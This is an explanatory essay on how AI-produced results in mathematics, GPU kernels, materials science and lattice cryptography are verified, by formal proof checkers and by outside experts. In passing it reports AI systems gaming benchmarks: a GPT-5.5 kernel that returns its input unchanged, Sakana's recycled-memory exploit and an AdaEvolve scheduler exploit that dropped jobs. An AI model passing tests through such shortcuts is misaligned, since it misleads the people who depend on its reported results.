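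The general proof takes a few lines. Suppose the next entry is m. For each base d, let dᵉ be the first power not yet in the list, so dᵉ is at least m. The earlier powers of d add up to (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (m − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these sums over all the bases gives at least m − 1, because the reciprocals 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So m is at most 1 more than the sum of the earlier entries, as the criterion requires.

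In a 1996 paper, Erdős and three colleagues posed a harder version of the problem, in which the sums may not use the smallest powers. Aristotle's proof does not cover that version, because without the 1s, the list for 3, 4 and 7 starts with 3 and the argument fails at the first step. Erdős did pose the easier version in later papers, so Aristotle solved one of his problems, though he probably had the harder one in mind.

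Lean checked the proof correctly, and the formal statement was a faithful translation of what Erdős wrote. But what he wrote differed from what he meant, and no program can check for that. Such mismatches aren't rare, since most of the technically correct answers in the study by Feng and colleagues also missed the intended problem.

### Correct, but new?

An exact verifier establishes that a candidate meets a specification, but it does not establish that the specification is the right one or that the answer is new. The ten Erdős solutions that an OpenAI executive announced in October 2025 would have passed any correctness check, although they were not new.

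AlphaEvolve's evaluator scored answers the same way whether the system had recalled or discovered them, so a score showed little about where an answer came from. As a test, Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve several classical inequalities whose best cases mathematicians already knew. The answer to one is a bell curve, which AlphaEvolve proposed either at once or after one or two rounds. The researchers attributed this to the language model recognising the formula. The model did not seem to connect another inequality with the literature. On that one, AlphaEvolve reached 1.508 by itself and about 1.533 with hints, below the true value of about 1.5675.

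AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional set of points with a line in every direction is a more ambiguous case. Nobody had given AlphaEvolve the paper with the best known construction, but its set matched that construction outside a three-dimensional slice, apart from trivial changes, and was fairly similar inside it. The researchers still considered it a great example of the system finding deep structure. It could equally be a known result partly reproduced from training data, with a small improvement, and checking the set cannot show which it is.

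### How much of kernel testing could be exact

Parts of the kernel test could become exact with little effort. A function such as ReLU handles each number separately, and a 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values. KernelBench's ReLU task already processes 1.6 billion numbers in a single run, so three runs could cover every value. GPT-5.5's shortcut of returning the input unchanged would fail on negative values. The test would still not rule out errors that depend on position, because a kernel could treat some positions in the array differently.

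This doesn't work for operations that combine many numbers, such as matrix multiplication, because they have too many possible inputs. These operations need a proof, and the first difficulty is deciding what to prove. Floating-point arithmetic rounds after every step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In 32-bit floating point, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. A fast kernel usually adds numbers in a different order from the reference implementation, so requiring identical outputs would rule out almost every useful kernel.

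A workable specification would say that the kernel's formula must equal the reference's when no rounding takes place, and that its rounding error must stay below a stated limit for all permitted inputs. The first requirement calls for the kind of check that works for Strassen's method. Both requirements can be proved. It can also be proved that a kernel computes every output number from its inputs and writes it to the output, which would have ruled out Sakana's recycled-memory exploit without any test runs. Someone still has to choose the error limit and the permitted inputs, and the dispute over lower precision shows that people disagree about these.

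A kernel's speed will still have to be measured. A program can count the kernel's operations exactly, but the running time depends on the processor, its temperature and what else it is running. Nor can anyone prove which baseline is the right one to compare against.

### How much of crystal discovery could be exact

For crystals, less can be verified exactly. Once every compound has an energy, a computer can find the convex hull exactly in a finite calculation using whole numbers or fractions. But the energies come from approximate calculations and often differ between databases. Computing the hull exactly would make the result look more certain without correcting errors in the energies.

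Exact verification could help more in the search for disguised versions of known compounds. The metals in a cell with 12 metal atoms can be arranged on its sites in a limited number of ways, so a program could in principle test every way of treating similar elements as interchangeable and compare each result with every known structure. The search would be complete for a given database and a given rule about which elements count as similar. But a program that applied the MatterGen team's 10% rule without error would probably still have accepted TaCr₂O₆ as new.

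Whether a powder contains the predicted crystal is a physical question, but a computer can only analyze the powder's measured X-ray pattern. A proof about the fit to that pattern cannot correct for a compound that nobody thought to include or a faint line that the instrument missed.

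## What independent experts add

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal version of its Claude model had found the results, and Lean had accepted the proofs. One paper describes a quantum attack on two US encryption standards already in wide use. Lean's check doesn't establish whether the attack puts anyone's data at risk, because that depends on how much computing the attack needs and how people use the standards. A panel of outside cryptographers published its assessment of that risk the same day.

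### The attack on lattice cryptography

Lattice cryptography relies on equations that are slightly wrong. Anyone can solve 3x + 5y = 21 and 2x + y = 7 to get x = 2 and y = 3. But if there are hundreds of unknowns and each right-hand side has a small random error, the errors accumulate and the usual method fails. The unknowns are the secret key.

The two standards are ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. They save space by generating many equations from a short list of numbers. The unknowns are arranged in k blocks of n numbers each, and the smallest version of ML-KEM has two blocks of 256. Cryptographers call this regular pattern "structure", and the new attack exploits it.

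CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time as roughly n raised to the power poly(k) × log n, where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If the exponent were just log₂ n, the attack would take 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps for n = 256 and 512⁹ = 2⁸¹ for n = 512. An attack that takes 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2⁵¹². Larger blocks would therefore add much less security than cryptographers had assumed.

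The part of the exponent that this example leaves out matters a great deal in practice. If it multiplied the exponent by 16, n = 256 would take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, which no computer could carry out.

### What the panel concluded

CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, has 21 members, mostly university researchers, who serve in a personal capacity. Anthropic had given several of them the results on 16 November. They concluded that the attack does not break the standards. It needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions.

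The panel also pointed out that, in the theorem, the attack gains its advantage as n grows, but the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks, which increases k.

The panel recommended that organisations keep adopting the new standards, because quantum computers could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also suggested choosing the highest security level an application can support and combining methods based on different mathematics. These recommendations required comparing several systems and weighing the risks of delay, so they could not have come from a proof about one attack.

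The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will reduce the resources needed to break the standards as people use them. The panel called its statement an initial assessment and used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate the resources it needs.

Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, adds that no human mathematicians had independently checked the proofs. Lean had checked them against formal statements, but only AI models had compared those statements with the papers. This gap does little to weaken the panel's main conclusion, because a theorem weaker than claimed would threaten the standards less. It matters more for long-term confidence in structured lattices, which would fall only if the theorem is as strong as claimed.

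Anthropic told the panel that it had found no better attack using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. A failed search is hard to interpret without knowing how thorough it was. The panel therefore urged AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into each.

### Other readings of the same result

Before the paper was out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a much more alarming account in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026). He inferred from the paper's title that some of the main "post-quantum" methods were not really post-quantum, although he expected the attack to be impractical. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the update Aaronson wrote once he had the paper. The computation required grows exponentially with a polynomial in the number of blocks, so the effect on real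 encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that part. An expert's first reaction to an announcement is thus much less reliable than their reading of the paper.

NIST (2026), the US agency that sets the standards, wrote on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It gave no technical reasons, as Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, so outsiders have nothing to check. Anthropic said the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards, according to a Reuters report that Tsai quotes. These positions are compatible because a standard can be secure today even if its long-term security is less certain.

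Some cryptographers already distrusted structured lattices. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued that no expert would now rely on ideal lattices, the special case with a single block, as a foundation for security. It criticised a 2012 paper that claimed strong guarantees for a related problem. Vadim Lyubashevsky and Chris Peikert, who wrote that paper with one other person, are on the review panel. They are independent of Anthropic but have a professional stake in lattice cryptography. The panel doesn't look defensive, though, since it strongly recommends that NIST standardise alternatives based on other designs.

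Outside review is much less useful to the public when the result is secret. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed other discoveries that affect encryption now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they did not identify the affected systems. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret, so nobody else can judge whether those experts asked the right questions.

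### A new construction in the Unique Games proof

Lean also accepted OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but a specialist had to judge whether the proof contained a new idea. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years, read the paper on the night of its release. Her husband, Aaronson, published her first impressions, in which she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction.

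A code in this sense turns a short answer into a long string of bits, so that a test can detect cheating by reading only a few of them. Researchers had often used the "long code", which records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about a value. For a value with ten possibilities, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such questions, so the code has 1,024 bits. The "short code" keeps only some of the questions. Moshkovitz recognised that OpenAI's code was neither, but she thought there might be another proof that uses a more natural code.

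She also reported that the paper proved the conjecture's main applications directly, without using the conjecture. This is useful to researchers who care more about those applications than about the conjecture.

Her judgement carries weight because she knows the earlier attempts and had no part in this one. But she sent it in text messages within hours of the release, and it covers the construction, not every step of the proof. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. It mentioned earlier work without explaining why those methods could succeed despite known impossibility results, and many of its citations were irrelevant. She had to ask an AI model to assemble two of the proof's key claims from pieces scattered through the text.

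A hard-to-read paper can also hide a mismatch with its formal version. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, cites three researchers who argue that a Lean formalisation does not match the written proof. This would not undermine a theorem that Lean has accepted, but readers could be learning an argument that nobody has checked.

### A kernel competition with outside judges

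For *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) entered their kernels in a competition run by other people. Their system, TTT-Discover, keeps training a language model while it works on a single problem, rewarding it for its best attempts instead of its average performance. A typical run has 50 rounds of 512 attempts and costs about $500.

GPU MODE, a community of kernel programmers, held a contest for the fastest version of TriMul, a step in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. After the contest ended, its leaderboards still accepted entries for two Nvidia processors, the H100 and the older A100. TTT-Discover's kernel took 1,161 microseconds on the H100, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry, a speedup of 1.18x. On the A100 it took 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,532 for the best human entry, a speedup of 2.06x.

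This setup avoids several of the problems that made Sakana's figures unreliable. The organisers chose the task and wrote the test, and the baseline was the best work of human competitors instead of unoptimised PyTorch. The search timed its candidates only on an H100, so the A100 result can't be the luckiest of many A100 measurements. A server problem prevented entries for two other processors, and the organisers verified those measurements separately.

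Three organisers, Matej Sirovatka, Alex Zhang and Mark Saroufim, also read the code. They explained that the speed of this task is limited by moving data through memory, not by arithmetic. The kernel merges many small steps to reduce memory traffic and leaves the large matrix multiplication to Nvidia's library. They found this approach similar to the best human solution but better executed. So the speed record was real, but it didn't come from a new method.

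The contest organisers' main reservation was that the kernel stores intermediate results as 16-bit numbers. The rules and tolerances allow this, but the organisers warned that it could cause numerical instability in full workloads. The largest number this format can hold is 65,504, so it can't store the product of 300 and 300. A kernel can therefore pass every test and still fail in a network that produces larger numbers than the tests did.

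How much other reviewers added depended on the field. The mathematician Davide Torlo reviewed new bounds for two problems about step functions and noted that anyone can verify them by evaluating each function at a finite list of points. His review therefore mainly confirmed something a computer could check by itself.

The expert's contribution was more important in biology. TTT-Discover modified MAGIC, a standard program for removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells, and raised its benchmark score from 0.64 to between 0.71 and 0.73. Eric Sun of MIT called the change simple and consistent with MAGIC's approach. But he cautioned that a better score may not lead to new biological insights, and he wanted tests on tasks that matter to biologists. Yuksekgonul and colleagues included a similar warning with the result.

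They formally define a discovery as any candidate that scores higher than the best known one. Sun's reservation and the organisers' warning are both about things the score does not measure.

The team had asked for the reviews and thanked the reviewers in the paper, so the reviewers were not a random or adversarial group. But the team also published an unsuccessful result from a second GPU MODE contest, in which its kernels did not beat the best human entry by a statistically significant margin on any of three machines.

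### Use in production

Running a program in a real system tests it on inputs that nobody chose for a benchmark. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that a rule AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to machines had been running in Google's data centres for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. Google also reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up a kernel used to train its Gemini models by 23%, which shortened the training by 1%.

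The two Gemini figures are consistent if the kernel accounted for about 5% of the training time. A 1.23x speedup reduces the kernel's running time by about 19%, and 19% of 5% is roughly 1%. But these are the company's own figures, from systems that outsiders can't inspect.

Long use is good evidence that a system works correctly, because engineers would soon notice a scheduler that dropped jobs the way AdaEvolve's exploit did. It is weaker evidence that the baseline was strong. The 0.7% saving is measured against Google's previous rule, and a specialist with the same data might have found a rule as good as the new one. The same doubt applies to AlphaChip's layouts.

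### The limits of expert review

The A-Lab's mistaken claims of novelty passed peer review at *Nature*, and correcting 17 days of robotic work took over two years. Referees of the MatterGen paper caught one known compound but missed the close match to TaCr₂O₆. A new analysis of the X-ray data, which referees seldom have time to do, revealed that match.

Cryptographers also miss weaknesses. HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack, found with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens HAWK. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the public announcement, according to *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* in the newsletter qtonicquantum. Their withdrawal is unusually strong confirmation because they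 had good reason to look for a mistake in the attack.

The amount of material may now be a bigger problem than the quality of review. Aaronson counts 372 results in OpenAI's October release, and he wrote the day after the release that people had understood almost none of the proofs. In theoretical computer science alone, *OpenAI Math Collection* lists 73 papers on 40 topics. If each of the 372 results took a specialist one month to read, the whole set would take 31 years of specialists' time. Many of these topics have only a few specialists, so adding reviewers from other fields would not help much.

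Lean reduces this burden by checking each step, but experts still have to compare statements, trace earlier ideas and explain the proof. Gasarch predicts that people will eventually read the proofs and write clearer versions, and says repeatedly that this will take time. His co-blogger Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a more readable account of the Unique Games proof and got one. This seems a sensible use of AI, since an error in the explanation can't invalidate the proof Lean checked. Gasarch asks why OpenAI didn't do the same before publishing.

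More reviewers would not settle disputes about definitions either, such as the one over whether the A-Lab's disordered products count as successes.

### Cheaper checks

Publishing the object itself is among the least expensive ways to help reviewers. Yuksekgonul and colleagues released their kernels, so later teams could run them. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in Thought Space*, tested one on an H100, and *EurekAgent* (2026) reports a test on an A100. Jiang's team also measured the kernel from *K-Search* (2026), a rival system whose developers had timed it themselves because the contest no longer accepted entries:

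| Kernel and processor | Published time (microseconds) | Time in another team's test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Discover, H100 | 1,161 | 1,262 | 9% slower |
| TTT-Discover, A100 | 2,198 | 2,248 | 2% slower |
| K-Search, H100 | 1,030 | 1,131 | 10% slower |

These differences don't suggest cheating, since the H100 tests used different software versions, which can easily affect a kernel's speed. But the differences are large compared with many claimed improvements. Jiang and colleagues report 1,129 microseconds for their own kernel, which is 0.2% faster than the time they measured for K-Search's kernel but almost 10% slower than K-Search's published time.

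Reruns are therefore most useful when one team tests all the kernels on the same machine. *EurekAgent* downloaded the leading entries and ran each ten times in random order, leaving the original test unchanged. Asking the organisers also helps. *Aster* (2026) had optimised its kernel for 94 rounds in a different software setup from TTT-Discover's. The organisers helped find the right setup, and *Aster* restarted the search before announcing a time of 1,114 microseconds.

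An outside check before the announcement takes some time but can prevent a public correction. Anthropic gave HAWK's authors the attack in June, weeks before publication, and gave the lattice results to members of the panel two weeks ahead. But news of a private review can leak. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, describes about ten days of alarming rumours before the lattice papers appeared, and Martin reports false claims that the widely used RSA system had been broken. A short review with a fixed publication date would limit this problem.

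Naming the reviewers and printing their comments in full takes almost no effort, and it lets readers judge whether the reviewers know the field, whether they have a stake in the result, and what they examined. The TTT-Discover paper does this, so readers can see that the organisers approved the speed record but worried about 16-bit numbers. Readers would not have learned of that reservation from a bare statement that experts had reviewed the work.
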